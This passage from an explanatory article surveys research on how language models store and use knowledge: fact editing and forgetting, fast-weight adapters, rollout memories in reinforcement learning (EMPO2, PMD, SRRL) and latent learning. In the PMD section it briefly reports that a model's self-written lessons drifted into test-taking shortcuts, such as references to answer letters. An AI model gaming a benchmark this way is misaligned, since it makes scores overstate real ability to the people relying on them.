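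O'Neill compared two kinds of training data. "Bare-statement" data repeats the sentence stating the fact in two trivial framings. "Study" data contains paraphrases, questions with answers, worked implications, and contrasts with what one would normally expect. The table shows how many points study data gained or lost relative to bare-statement data after 96 training steps.

| Question type | Example | Effect of study data |
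|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is odd about Zorvathine and temperature? | −11 |
| Paraphrase | What happens to Zorvathine in severe cold? | −13 |
| Application | How could someone liquefy a solid piece of it? | +21 |
| Composition | Could a flask made of it hold liquid nitrogen? | +18 |
| Counterfactual | Does chilling it cause melting or freezing? | +29 |

Bare statements therefore produce a model that is better at repeating the fact and worse at using it. O'Neill measured this difference by grading every answer both leniently and strictly, then subtracting strict accuracy from lenient accuracy. Suppose the model responds to the question about the flask by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. This is correct under lenient grading because the conclusion follows from it, but incorrect under strict grading because the model never said whether the flask would hold.

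In a controlled experiment on 32 facts, training on bare statements left a gap of 27.4 points. Training on 24 varied restatements cut the gap to 5.4, although none of them drew a conclusion from the fact. Training on examples that did draw conclusions scored 8.7 points lower than training on the restatements. Varied wording therefore seems to matter more than showing the model how to reason, at least for facts this simple. Active Reading also relies on varied data, which the model writes for itself as study material. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* reports that models learn considerably more this way than from plain fine-tuning.

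Even good training data didn't make facts in the weights as useful as facts in the prompt. On composition questions, the model scored 60% after study training and 70% with the best training method, compared with 83% when it could read the fact in the prompt. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* (Shah, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that models can retrieve newly trained facts but struggle to chain them together. A related weakness is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer from B to A.

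### What later facts do to earlier ones

O'Neill then wrote twenty facts one after another, merging each fact's adapter into the model before training the next. After the twentieth, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when all the training used bare statements, and 46% when it used study data. The model had initially learned the bare-statement facts, with 65% accuracy before any later writes. In a separate test with one hundred writes, accuracy with study data levelled off at 25–28%.

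Another experiment found that study data does not store a fact more firmly. O'Neill stored 24 facts by each method, then made ten more writes of either kind, and counted only questions the model had answered correctly at the start. The table shows the percentage it still answered correctly at the end.

| How the model learned the earlier fact | Later writes: bare statements | Later writes: study data |
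|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Study data | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model retained an earlier fact depended almost entirely on the data that came afterwards, rather than on how it had learned the fact, so one badly prepared batch of updates could damage carefully installed knowledge. Writing facts into the weights as bare statements also made the model much worse at using facts in its prompt, which suggests that this method harms the model generally as well as the earlier facts.

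A model that can't answer questions about a fact may still have a trace of it. O'Neill measured the log-probability that the model gives to the fact's sentence $s$ and computed how much of the original increase was left:

$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{now}}(s) - \log p_{\text{before}}(s)}{\log p_{\text{after}}(s) - \log p_{\text{before}}(s)}$$

"Before" and "after" refer to the training on that fact. If the value was −40 before, −10 just after and is −20 now, then $R = 20/30$, or about two thirds. For facts on which the model failed every question, the median $R$ was 57% with bare statements and 67% with study data, after correcting for the rise that any similar sentence receives. Among the bare-statement model's wrong answers about these facts, 70% contained the most recently written fact.

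O'Neill concludes that later training destroys access to a fact but leaves the fact in storage. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because only three study facts failed every question and the bare-statement model was too damaged overall to be a clean test. A model can also keep assigning a sentence high probability after losing some of what once made the sentence usable. Restoring the statement to the prompt led to correct answers on 77–80% of questions about forgotten study facts, but a model that had never learned the fact could also have answered from the prompt.

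Access problems also appeared without a long series of later writes. O'Neill tested fourteen pairs of facts with questions that required both. The model got 32% right with both facts in its weights and 91% with both in its prompt. When asked only to state a learned fact, it produced the right content 34% of the time. This qualifies the claim that weight updates make retrieval unnecessary, because the model still has to recall the fact even though the software no longer has to search for it. An engineer can't fix a failed recall by improving a search index.

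General abilities were easier to protect than earlier facts. In context distillation, a teacher model has the fact in its prompt, and a student model without the fact in its prompt learns to match the teacher's predictions token by token. When the teacher was the current, repeatedly altered model, scores on a test of general abilities fell by 31 points after twenty writes, and accuracy on earlier facts fell to 21%. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher was the safest sequential method in the study. General abilities rose by 2 points, but accuracy on earlier facts was still only 54%.

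Training on all the facts together worked better. Adapters trained on 100 or 200 facts at once answered 62–72% of questions about them, and with a frozen teacher even 200 facts barely affected general abilities. We would expect this from the model with two weights, since all the facts can influence the solution at the same time. Yet when O'Neill wrote 100 facts in sequence, stopping after every 20 to retrain a fresh copy of the model on all the facts so far, the final accuracy was 25%, compared with 28% without the retraining. O'Neill doesn't explain why.

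These results concern small models and invented facts, and O'Neill leaves open whether skills fail in the same way. The results therefore weaken the case for storing facts in weights much more than the case for using weights to improve how an agent works in general.

### Weights that change during a task

If long sequences of updates cause trouble, an agent could train an adapter during one task and discard it afterwards. Researchers call such temporary changes fast weights. In TMEM, the system that Ren and colleagues built, the agent acts according to

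$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0 + \Delta_t}(\cdot \mid q, h_t, m_t)$$

where $a_t$ is its next output, $q$ is the task, $h_t$ is the recent history and $m_t$ is any text memory. The base weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed during the episode, while the adapter $\Delta_t$ changes. When the text exceeds a set length, such as 4,096 tokens, the agent writes questions and answers about what has happened. The software trains the adapter on these pairs and clears the history. The agent then continues with an altered adapter and an empty context apart from the task.

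Although the formula has a place for $m_t$, TMEM carries no text memory forward. Its experiments therefore compare weights with text and don't measure the benefit of adding weight updates to a text memory. The table gives F1 scores before any reinforcement learning. LongMemEval-S and LoCoMo test question answering over long conversations, and the search task combines four questions in one episode.

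| Task and model | No memory | Summary | Retrieval | TMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S, Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 36.5 | 29.2 | 41.2 |
| LongMemEval-S, Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 41.9 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen3-4B | 23.3 | 20.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen3-8B | 18.5 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| Search, Qwen3-4B | 18.3 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 26.7 |
| Search, Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.4 |

TMEM scores 5 to 10 points higher than the better text method on LongMemEval-S and at most 2.5 points higher on the other tasks. Some of this advantage may come from training the adapter on questions and answers, a format that resembles the tests. When Ren and colleagues trained it on the raw conversation instead, the LongMemEval-S score dropped from 41.2 to 10.4, far below either text method. The text methods used summaries or linked notes, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the format from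 the benefit of the weights. A test that gave an agent the same questions and answers as text would separate them.

Reinforcement learning can also improve what TMEM writes. Ren and colleagues rewarded the base model for final answers, which encouraged it to produce more useful training pairs and better actions. This added about 5 points on both conversation benchmarks, compared with roughly 3 for each of the text methods.

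*ReTTT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter on an agent's lessons about how to proceed. Every five steps, the agent reviews what has happened and writes lessons about progress, failures, remaining goals and ways to recover. The software discards lessons that the record doesn't support, keeps up to twelve in a text memory, and trains the adapter on the new or revised ones plus up to two old ones. The adapted model then both acts and writes the next lessons, but reads the text memory only while reviewing. The software resets the memory and the adapter when the episode ends.

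Qwen3.5-9B completed 47.1% of simulated household tasks unmodified, 51.4% with a method that trains on the raw record of the run, and 63.6% with the version of ReTTT that writes lessons as questions and answers. The corresponding figures were 10.8%, 15.0% and 26.7% on science tasks, and 33.3%, 40.0% and 43.3% on software repair, where ReTTT's lead over raw training was two tasks out of 60. Training on the raw record gave no benefit on the longest household tasks. The agent trained this way misplaced about 39 objects per 100 long tasks, compared with about 6 per 100 short ones.

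These scores combine the benefit of writing lessons with the benefit of training on them. A narrower test comes closer to isolating what weights add to text. When Li and colleagues had the unadapted model review the run and write lessons, while the adapted model continued to act, success on household tasks fell from 63.6% to 56.4%. The reviewer could read the text memory in both versions, so the 7-point difference comes from its adapter. In an example from the paper, the adapted reviewer turned failed searches into specific advice about where to look next, while the unadapted one repeated general advice.

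### Cost and reversal

Training during a task can be faster than retrieval. On LongMemEval-S, TMEM took 6.6 seconds per episode, compared with 5.1 for summaries and 15.3 for retrieval, but it needed 22.9 GB of GPU memory, compared with about 13 GB for either text method. Ren and colleagues ran one episode at a time, so these figures don't show the overhead of serving thousands of users who each need a different adapter. Engram's approach has that overhead too, and it also needs access to the model's weights, which providers of closed models don't normally give.

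Fast weights are easy to reverse because the software discards them after the episode, but the agent then loses what it learned. A lasting adapter keeps what the agent learned, but removing a single item from it is harder. Sparse updates could make removal easier. Each step for a single fact changes at most 500 slots with 1,024 numbers each, so a developer could save about half a million old values and restore them later if no later update had changed the same slots.

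The more dependable way to delete something a model has learned is to keep the original records, delete the unwanted one, and train a new adapter from the original model on the rest. Training the model on other material until it stops answering isn't safe, because the facts that O'Neill's model forgot left a measurable trace. O'Neill recommends roughly the retraining approach, with weights used as a cache for information that also exists elsewhere. The developer then needs both a store and a training process.

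## Systems that store episodes while they train

When a developer retrains a model from saved records, the store only supplies data. Some newer designs connect the store more closely to training: the system saves text about its rollouts while it trains, and that text shapes the next weight updates.

Ordinary reinforcement learning discards rollouts once an update has used their rewards. This wastes information, according to Salesforce's *Can Language Models Remember What They Learn?*, because a model in training repeatedly meets similar problems, and its attempts together show which approaches keep working. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rollouts contribute nothing, even when the failures clearly show the mistake.

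Training on the old rollouts again is not a simple fix because earlier weights produced them, and they may contain errors the model no longer makes. A stored note is more flexible because the current model can read it and then produce a new rollout.

Most of these designs aim at internalisation, which means training a model to do without the store what it could first do only with it. In the earlier notation, the goal is

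$$\pi_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \approx \pi_\theta(y \mid [x;\, M(x)])$$

so the new weights $\theta'$ should respond to the task alone as the old weights responded to the task plus the retrieved text. O'Neill's context distillation did this with invented facts. The designs below try it with a model's own attempts.

### Notes that change where an agent looks

In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to fix a failure of exploration in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of primary-school science experiments. In one task, the agent must focus on a red light bulb and then build a circuit that lights it. The agent starts in a hallway with no bulb, tries to focus on the bulb anyway, and fails with a score of −100. Training with GRPO did little to change this, because the score doesn't indicate that the agent should look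 in another room.

Their system, EMPO2, uses the failed rollout. When the rollout ends, the model that acted in it writes a one-sentence tip about what happened, what it found out and how far it was from finishing. Here the tip records that the model could not find the bulb in the hallway. The software saves the tip with an action and the score, indexed by an embedding of the conversation. The memory store holds only these condensed memories, not raw episodes.

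When the agent is in the hallway again on a later attempt, the software finds the tips that meet a similarity threshold and puts the highest-scoring ones, up to ten, in the prompt. In an example from the paper, the agent reads the warning about the failed search and goes to the workshop. A drawback of ranking by score is that such a warning no longer reaches the prompt once the store holds ten similar tips with higher scores. MemRL also ranks memories partly by how runs turned out, but it does not change the weights.

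The trainer can then update the weights in two ways. An on-policy update leaves the tips in the prompt, which trains the model to act well on tips. An off-policy update takes them out. The actions are still the ones the model chose after reading the tips, but the trainer now adjusts how probable those actions are without them. Apart from limits on the size of each update, training tries to increase

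$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, u)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a \mid s, u)}\,\hat{A}$$

where $a$ is the action, $s$ the state, $u$ the task, $\hat{A}$ the advantage of the rollout, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ the weights before the update. The tips appear nowhere in the formula.

Suppose the agent in the hallway goes to the workshop 60% of the time with the tip and 5% of the time without it. The off-policy update raises the 5% if the rollout scores above its group's average and lowers it if the rollout scores below, so the model doesn't learn bad advice merely because it was in the prompt. By default, about a quarter of training iterations use tips, and two thirds of those end in an off-policy update.

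If the training works, the finished agent goes to the workshop without reading anything. Its weights make that action more likely, and it has no record of the failed rollout.

Off-policy updates can make training collapse. To prevent this, the trainer ignores any token whose probability without the tips is below a threshold. But this excludes the tokens for which the model most needed the tips.

Liu, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five variants of each ScienceWorld task and tested it on unseen variants, with the memory switched off. EMPO2 averaged 75.9, GRPO 33.2 and the untrained model −61.3. Reflexion, an earlier method that saves written reflections and leaves the weights fixed, averaged 17.1. On the electrical task that includes the red bulb, EMPO2 scored 94.3 and GRPO 15.1. EMPO2's average gain over GRPO was 42.7 points. The paper reports this as 128.6%, but a percentage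 means little on a scale that runs from −100 to 100.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, EMPO2 bought the right product 76.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO without EMPO2's memory, reached 75.2%. The EMPO2 and GiGPO results each vary by about four points between runs. The tips therefore seem to help most when an agent has to find out where things are.

Besides using tips, EMPO2 differs from GRPO by giving the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, equal to $1/n$ when $n$ similar states are already stored. On a paint-mixing task, removing the bonus made learning level off at a lower score. When Liu, Kim and colleagues cut the share of rollouts with tips from 25% to 10% on the same task, performance fell to roughly that of GRPO. That run presumably kept the bonus, so the tips appear to matter too. Dropping either of the updates that use tips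 also worsened results on two tasks.

The trained agent can still use a store, though it doesn't need one. Liu, Kim and colleagues gave agents a different kind of task and let the agents collect new tips while the weights stayed fixed. Across three changes of task, the EMPO2 agent's scores rose by an average of 136% within ten steps. Agents trained with GRPO improved less reliably and sometimes did worse than the untrained model. The researchers call the finding preliminary because they tested only three changes.

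### A teacher that reads the notes

EMPO2 gives its notes to the agent that acts, whereas *Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) gives notes to a teacher. Its method, PMD, extends SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which one model is both student and teacher. The student answers a problem. The teacher reads extra material, such as feedback or a correct answer from the same group of attempts, and assigns probabilities to each token of the student's answer. SDPO discards the extra material after the update, while PMD adds a memory bank that lasts throughout training.

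The bank has three levels, and one of the paper's chemistry questions illustrates them. The question gives a molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters, and asks for its molar mass. In one attempt, the model misreads the string `C1CC1`, which stands for a ring of three carbon atoms, and picks the wrong answer. In another attempt, it reads the string correctly.

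The software stores both attempts as "experience", keeping at most five successes and three failures per problem and rejecting near-duplicates. The student model then compares the successes with the failures and writes "insights" for that problem, such as a lesson to check ring symbols. Finally, the software groups similar questions, and another model turns their insights into "behaviours", general rules such as counting the hydrogen atoms that SMILES leaves out. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three steps in agent memory as a whole: storing trajectories, reflecting on them, and abstracting across many of them.

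Multiple-choice questions can lead to insights that are shortcuts, such as references to answer letters or general test-taking tips. In early biology runs, about 39% of the insights were of this kind. New instructions cut this to about 3%, according to a count based on matching suspicious phrases.

When the student next attempts the question, the teacher's prompt contains the problem's insights, three behaviours retrieved by similarity, and any correct answer or feedback available. Training reduces

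$$L = \sum_s \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<s}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, m, g, y_{<s})\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<s}$ is the student's answer before token $s$, $m$ is the memory, $g$ is the material from the current attempts, and $q$ gives the teacher's probabilities. KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.2. The teacher, having read the lesson about rings, gives it 0.7. The divergence is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.53$. If training raises the student's probability to 0.5, the divergence falls to about 0.09. The student gets a correction at every token in this way, where GRPO would give it one reward for the whole answer.

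The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B on SciKnowEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Version | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.9 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 69.4 | 41.2 |
| SDPO, with no bank | 74.4 | 47.9 |
| Growing bank, fixed weights | 54.0 | 35.9 |
| Fixed bank, trained weights | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| PMD, with the bank wiped after every step | 75.7 | 48.1 |
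| PMD | 77.2 | 51.7 |

PMD raised the science score by 29.3 points over the untrained model, but SDPO gained 26.5 of those without a bank. Reflecting on the current batch added another 1.3 points, and storing the results added 1.5. On code, storing them accounts for 3.6 of the 3.8 points that PMD adds to SDPO. Liu, Bansal and colleagues attribute the difference to how rare success is. One batch is often enough to show the right approach to a science question, while a working program may appear only once in many attempts.

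The run with a fixed bank suggests that storing rollouts and training on them later can hurt performance. On science, it did 9.4 points worse than SDPO, which had no bank. Liu, Bansal and colleagues attribute this to staleness, because the notes stayed the same as the student changed. But the notes may have been poor from the start, since they were written by the untrained model, which answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

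Another comparison adds the three levels one at a time. With only stored attempts in the bank, PMD scored 74.3 on science, practically the same as SDPO. Insights raised this to 75.7 and behaviours to 77.2. The raw episodes were useful as material for lessons, but showing them to the teacher directly added almost nothing. GPT-5.4 wrote the behaviours, so some of the last improvement may come from a stronger model's knowledge. This matters less for the comparison with the wiped bank, because both versions had behaviours.

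PMD also scored higher than SDPO with OLMo3-Instruct-7B, at 73.3 versus 69.5 on science and 51.1 versus 45.0 on code. Most of the science gain came from biology, which had only 50 test questions. For code, training used half the unit tests and evaluation used the full set, so the code score doesn't cleanly measure performance on new problems.

The student takes its tests without the bank, so any gains must be in its weights. It also picks up the teacher's style. Words such as "strategy" and "lesson" became more common in its answers during training, and its median biology answer reached 474 tokens, compared with 185 for SDPO. After annotating matching answers by hand, the researchers attributed about 120 of the extra tokens to comparing and rejecting options, and about 60 to justifying the reasoning by what had worked before. Comparing options probably helps. The references to what worked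 before are stranger, because the model has no access to its earlier attempts, and they may only be imitated phrases.

### Storing only the reviews that worked

Amin and Yildirim (2026), in *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation*, are more selective about what they save. Their models train on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The model makes three attempts at a problem. If all three are wrong, it writes a review of what went wrong and how to do better, and it can consult an earlier successful review as it writes. It then tries again with the new review in its prompt.

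If the second attempt is correct, the software stores the review, and training lowers

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)$$

where $y_2$ is the correct second answer and $x$ is the problem. The model needed the review to produce $y_2$, but the loss leaves it out, so the model learns to give that answer from the problem alone. The review itself also earns the reward of the attempt that follows it, which trains the model to write useful reviews. After training, the model runs without reviews or memory.

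Saving only reviews that precede a success keeps out many bad ones, but a useless review can still be stored as a proven strategy if the model's second attempt succeeds by luck. The review prompt also gives the model little information, since it marks the attempt as incorrect without revealing the right answer.

Qwen3-4B solved 77.8% of the test problems after this training, compared with 76.2% after ordinary GRPO with the same number of rollouts. For OLMo-3-7B the figures were 74.2% and 71.4%. These gains are about 21 and 37 problems out of 1,319, and the standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so the first gain in particular could be due to chance. Amin and Yildirim don't test a version without the memory, so the improvement could come entirely from second attempts and from imitating the successful ones.

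SRRL's training schedule also gave its memory little opportunity to help. Training ran for 219 updates of 32 episodes, roughly one pass through GSM8K's training set, so a stored review could help only with a different problem. PMD went through its training problems 20 times, so a lesson about one problem could help when that problem came up again.

### Training an agent to go on reading

Unlike the designs so far, which try to make the store unnecessary, *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) keeps the store and trains the model to use it well. The store contains every step of each episode, with no summaries. At the start of a task, the software retrieves the two most relevant episodes and puts them in the prompt. The training examples have the same format, with two retrieved episodes followed by a successful run for the model to imitate. A LoRA adapter is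 trained on the actions in that run, so it learns to act with past episodes in the prompt.

The store is read-only, and in the main experiments its episodes come from a scripted expert that the simulations provide. The agent therefore learns from the expert's episodes, including some in which the expert failed.

The tests use ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. Qwen 2.5-7B with ordinary LoRA training already solved 94.1% of ALFWorld's official held-out tasks, because those tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Ferraz and colleagues therefore trained on easier types of task and tested on harder types absent from training. For example, an agent might be trained to clean objects and then tested on heating one. The table gives percentage success rates on the hard tasks.

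| Model and benchmark | Retrieval only | LoRA only | LoRA, with retrieval added later | Trained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B, ALFWorld | 47.5 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 70.5 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B, ALFWorld | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Ministral 3-8B, ScienceWorld | 18.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 6.2 | 7.8 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
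| Gemma 3-4B, ScienceWorld | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because both agents can read the same store and differ only in their training. The difference is most striking for Gemma 3-4B on ALFWorld, where it could do almost nothing with retrieved episodes until it was trained to use them. But the same training didn't help it at all on ScienceWorld.

The comparison with LoRA alone is less even. For these results the store contained expert episodes of the hard tasks, so the agents with retrieval could read demonstrations of the very type of task they faced. With an empty store, Ministral's advantage from retrieval training disappeared on ALFWorld. (Tests with oracle retrieval, where researchers hand the model the right record, go a step further than a well-matched store.)

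Ferraz and colleagues also tested stores with fewer or lower-quality episodes. On ALFWorld, the trained Ministral agent did well with only five episodes per type of hard task, and also with episodes from a larger language model that made more mistakes than the expert. The agent failed all 61 hard tasks without retrieval, but did substantially better when it tried them again with only those failures in the store. On ScienceWorld, however, retrieving its own attempts made it perform worse.

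### What the finished system can consult

| Design | Contents of the store | Use during training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPO2 | One-sentence tips with an action and a score | In the prompt for about a quarter of the rollouts | The agent works without it, but can use a new one |
| PMD | Attempts, lessons on each problem, general rules | Only the teacher reads it | The bank stays on disk, and the model runs without it |
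| SRRL | Reviews that came before a correct answer | The model reads it while writing a review | The model runs without it |
| Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning | Whole episodes, mainly from a scripted expert | In the prompt for every training example | The agent reads it on every task |

PMD's software regularly saves its bank, so the bank can remain available after training. Liu, Bansal and colleagues gave a bank built with Qwen3-8B to models of the same family with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and it improved the science scores at every size. With five retrieved memories, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model without any. The bank is therefore usable as a separate text memory, although the model trained with it runs without it.

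For the deployed model, which can't consult the store, the store was only a training aid. Suppose PMD had taught the coding agent to use the `--serial` flag. If a colleague asked where the habit came from, the agent would have no saved run to cite, and deleting the lesson from the bank would not remove it from the weights. Salesforce calls the memory "a training scaffold, not a deployment dependency" and treats this as a strength because the finished model is simpler to run. Anyone who wants an agent to remember a particular event will see it as a limitation.

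Even granting this objection, the store made a difference. Wiping PMD's bank after every step lowered its code score by 3.6 points. The wiped version did the same kind of reflection but couldn't use lessons from earlier steps. In the same comparison on science questions, keeping the bank added only 1.5 points, which is small enough that a developer might reasonably do without it.

Two position papers argue that a long-lived agent permanently needs both a store and weight updates, which makes the store more than a training aid. Pink and colleagues describe three operations. Encoding moves the contents of the context window into an external store, retrieval brings them back, and consolidation trains the model on stored episodes so that general knowledge and skills end up in the weights. Their example is an agent that helps to develop Linux, which has more than 40 million lines of code and decades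 of discussion. The agent needs stored episodes to know why somebody made a particular decision. It also has to improve over the years without needing more computation for each new token, and they argue that it can't do that by accumulating episodes forever. Consolidation frees space in the store and lets the model generalise from many cases.

Dorovatas and colleagues propose a framework in which a model adapts quickly by reading its memory, while its weights change more slowly and stably. They blame the persistence of catastrophic forgetting on research that tried to put all new knowledge into one model's weights. Because the paper is a proposal, its argument depends on evidence from other work.

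The results from Ferraz and colleagues are the best evidence here that retrieval and learned weights work better together. On most of the hard tasks, neither retrieval nor LoRA alone came close to the agent trained with retrieval. But their agent never writes to its store during use, and it never consolidates anything from the store. PMD and SRRL encode and consolidate episodes, but only during training. TMEM turns new experience into weight changes during a task, but discards the changes afterward.

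EMPO2 comes closest to what the position papers propose. During training, it writes tips, retrieves them and trains their benefit into the weights. Afterwards, it can start a new store of tips in an unfamiliar setting, but its weights stay fixed. Training it further during use would require a reward for each task, which a simulation supplies automatically but a company's code repository usually doesn't. Each new round of training could also damage what earlier rounds had taught, as in O'Neill's experiments.

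## Which form of learning carries over to new questions

An agent sometimes needs details from an episode beyond the lesson it learned at the time. For example, a colleague might ask the coding agent whether it is safe to run two copies of the test suite at once. The answer depends on the shared database, which came up in the run involving the `--serial` flag. An agent that has only learned to add the flag may fail to answer, even if its training data contained everything it needed.

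### Learning before there is a use for it

Knowt's *Tolman (1948)*, a set of study notes, summarises a 1929 experiment in which Blodgett ran rats through a six-unit maze. One group found food at the end of every trial. Two other groups found none for the first few days and seemed to learn little. Once food appeared, their errors dropped sharply, so they must have been learning the maze all along.

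Edward Tolman called this latent learning. In a later experiment by Tolman and Honzik, one group of rats received no food reward for ten days, and Ormrod (2008) concludes that they learned as much in that time as rats rewarded from the start. Tolman inferred that animals can learn without a reward, but that a reward makes them more likely to use what they have learned.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that neural networks mostly fail at latent learning when they learn through their weights, and suggest that retrieving the original episode can make up for this. Animal studies provide some support, since damage to the hippocampal region impairs latent learning in some experiments, though not in all. In complementary learning systems theory, fast storage is usually valued for preventing forgetting. The benefit Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues propose is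 that a stored experience can later be used for purposes that nobody had in mind when it happened.

### Why training on one question may not teach another

Let $x$ be some information, $t$ a task that uses it, and $f(x,t)$ the correct output. (In the earlier formulas, $x$ stood for the text of the present task.) Training shows the model the sequence

$$[x,\; t,\; f(x,t)]$$

Another task $t'$ on the same information $x$ has the answer $f(x,t')$. The model may have learned tasks like $t'$ from other examples, and may answer this one correctly whenever $x$ is in its context window. Lampinen and colleagues claim that training on the sequence above still won't, in general, teach the model to produce $f(x,t')$ when $x$ isn't in context.

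Their example is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", with the training question "Who did Plato teach?" They predict the following results.

| Prompt after training | Where the fact has to come from | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | Prompt or weights | Correct |
| Who did Plato teach? | Weights | Correct |
| Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | Prompt | Correct |
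| Who taught Aristotle? | Weights | Usually wrong |

The last row shows the reversal curse. The second row shows that the model has learned the fact, and the third shows that it can reverse the fact when the sentence is in its context, but it can't reverse what it has learned without that sentence. Experiments use invented facts because any real language model was trained on text that describes Plato and Aristotle's relationship in both directions.

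The training loss helps to explain this. If each word is one token, the loss on the sentence is

$$-\log p(\text{Plato}) - \log p(\text{taught} \mid \text{Plato}) - \log p(\text{Aristotle} \mid \text{Plato taught})$$

Reducing the training loss makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught". The loss has no term for the probability of "Plato" as the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?", so training doesn't directly raise that probability. It could still rise as a side effect, since the model uses the same weights for all questions, but this has to be tested by experiment.

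The same reasoning applies to an agent that walks past a red sphere on its way to a blue pyramid. It learns moves that lead to the pyramid, but its training doesn't reward it for being able to find the sphere.

### What happened when researchers supplied the right episode

Lampinen and colleagues tested this mostly with small transformers trained from scratch, so that the models could not answer from earlier knowledge. The baseline model had only its weights. The other model also had oracle retrieval during training and testing, which means the researchers put at least one relevant episode in its context, usually alongside irrelevant ones picked at random. It received between three and seven episodes, depending on the task. This model was not trained to predict the retrieved text, so both models learned from the same number of tokens.

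The reversal test used 20,000 generated facts relating 1,000 invented entities. The training data contained the reverse of all but 200 of them. Although the baseline was trained on 19,800 examples of these relations being reversed, it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. With oracle retrieval, the model answered them very well.

The codebook test is harder because the model has to apply a rule. Each of 4,096 codebooks maps 40 input symbols to output symbols. The training data defines every codebook in full, but for some codebooks the encoding exercises never use certain symbols. For example, a definition might include "b becomes 4" when no exercise with that codebook contains a "b". After training, the baseline could recite the definition, and it could encode "b" when the definition was in the prompt. But it again scored close to zero when it had to encode such symbols from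 memory, while the model with retrieval did well.

Retrieval had a smaller advantage in a third test, which spread facts about 1,100 invented categories over short encyclopedia-style articles and offered 64 possible answers to each question. A model can guess that eagles have wings without combining any facts if nearly every bird in the data has them. The baseline did fairly well on reversals when it could use such associations. When the researchers weakened these associations, both models scored lower, and retrieval had a clearer but still modest lead.

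The fourth test was a maze with 20 objects, five of which were never goals during training in that maze. Some agents learned from images by reinforcement learning, and others learned by imitating optimal routes written as text. Agents with retrieval found these five objects significantly more often than agents without it, but much less often than they found the objects they had practised finding. Agents without retrieval also found some of the five, since an agent can come across an object by chance while exploring.

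Two control experiments on the simpler tests rule out mundane explanations. Giving the baseline much larger training batches didn't help with the missing reversals or the unused symbols. Retrieving only irrelevant episodes didn't help with reversals either, so the benefit came from what the episodes contained.

However, a model apparently has to learn to use earlier text within single examples before it can make much use of a retrieved episode. In the reversal data, one training example in eight contained a fact and its reverse together, which let the model practise using one to predict the other. When the researchers removed these examples and kept the retrieval, the score on missing reversals was only about 12%. The equivalent change to the codebook data left a score of about 6%. Pretrained language models have had plenty of practice using earlier text, but Ferraz and colleagues found that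 this wasn't enough for Gemma on household tasks.

### Finding the episode without an oracle

A deployed agent has no oracle to retrieve the right experience for it. Lampinen and colleagues say that they deliberately left out this retrieval problem, so their results are closer to an upper limit on what retrieval could add than to an estimate of what it adds now. In the imitation version of the maze, they gave especially strong help by supplying only relevant routes, and found that these had to start at or near the agent's current position.

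Random distractors are also easier to ignore than the wrong records a real search returns, which tend to resemble the right one. For example, an agent searching for notes on one repository's tests is more likely to get notes on another repository's tests than notes on an unrelated topic.

Similarity search is also most likely to fail when the new task differs from the old one, which is when latent learning matters most. MemRL and the basic version of Memento look for an old $t$ that resembles the new $t'$, but the agent needs a detail in $x$. A search for "run two copies of the suite" might find the old run because both mention tests. If the colleague instead asks whether a database migration could disturb anyone's work, a search over old requests would probably miss that run. Indexing the contents of each episode should help, but the index would be much larger and contain more plausible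 wrong matches.

### Writing the missing answers into the training data

If training on "Plato taught Aristotle" doesn't teach the reverse, a trainer can add "Aristotle's teacher was Plato" to the data. This is called data augmentation, and it works well for the facts the trainer augments. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset along with one document and asked it to infer what followed from the two together. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original data plus these additions.

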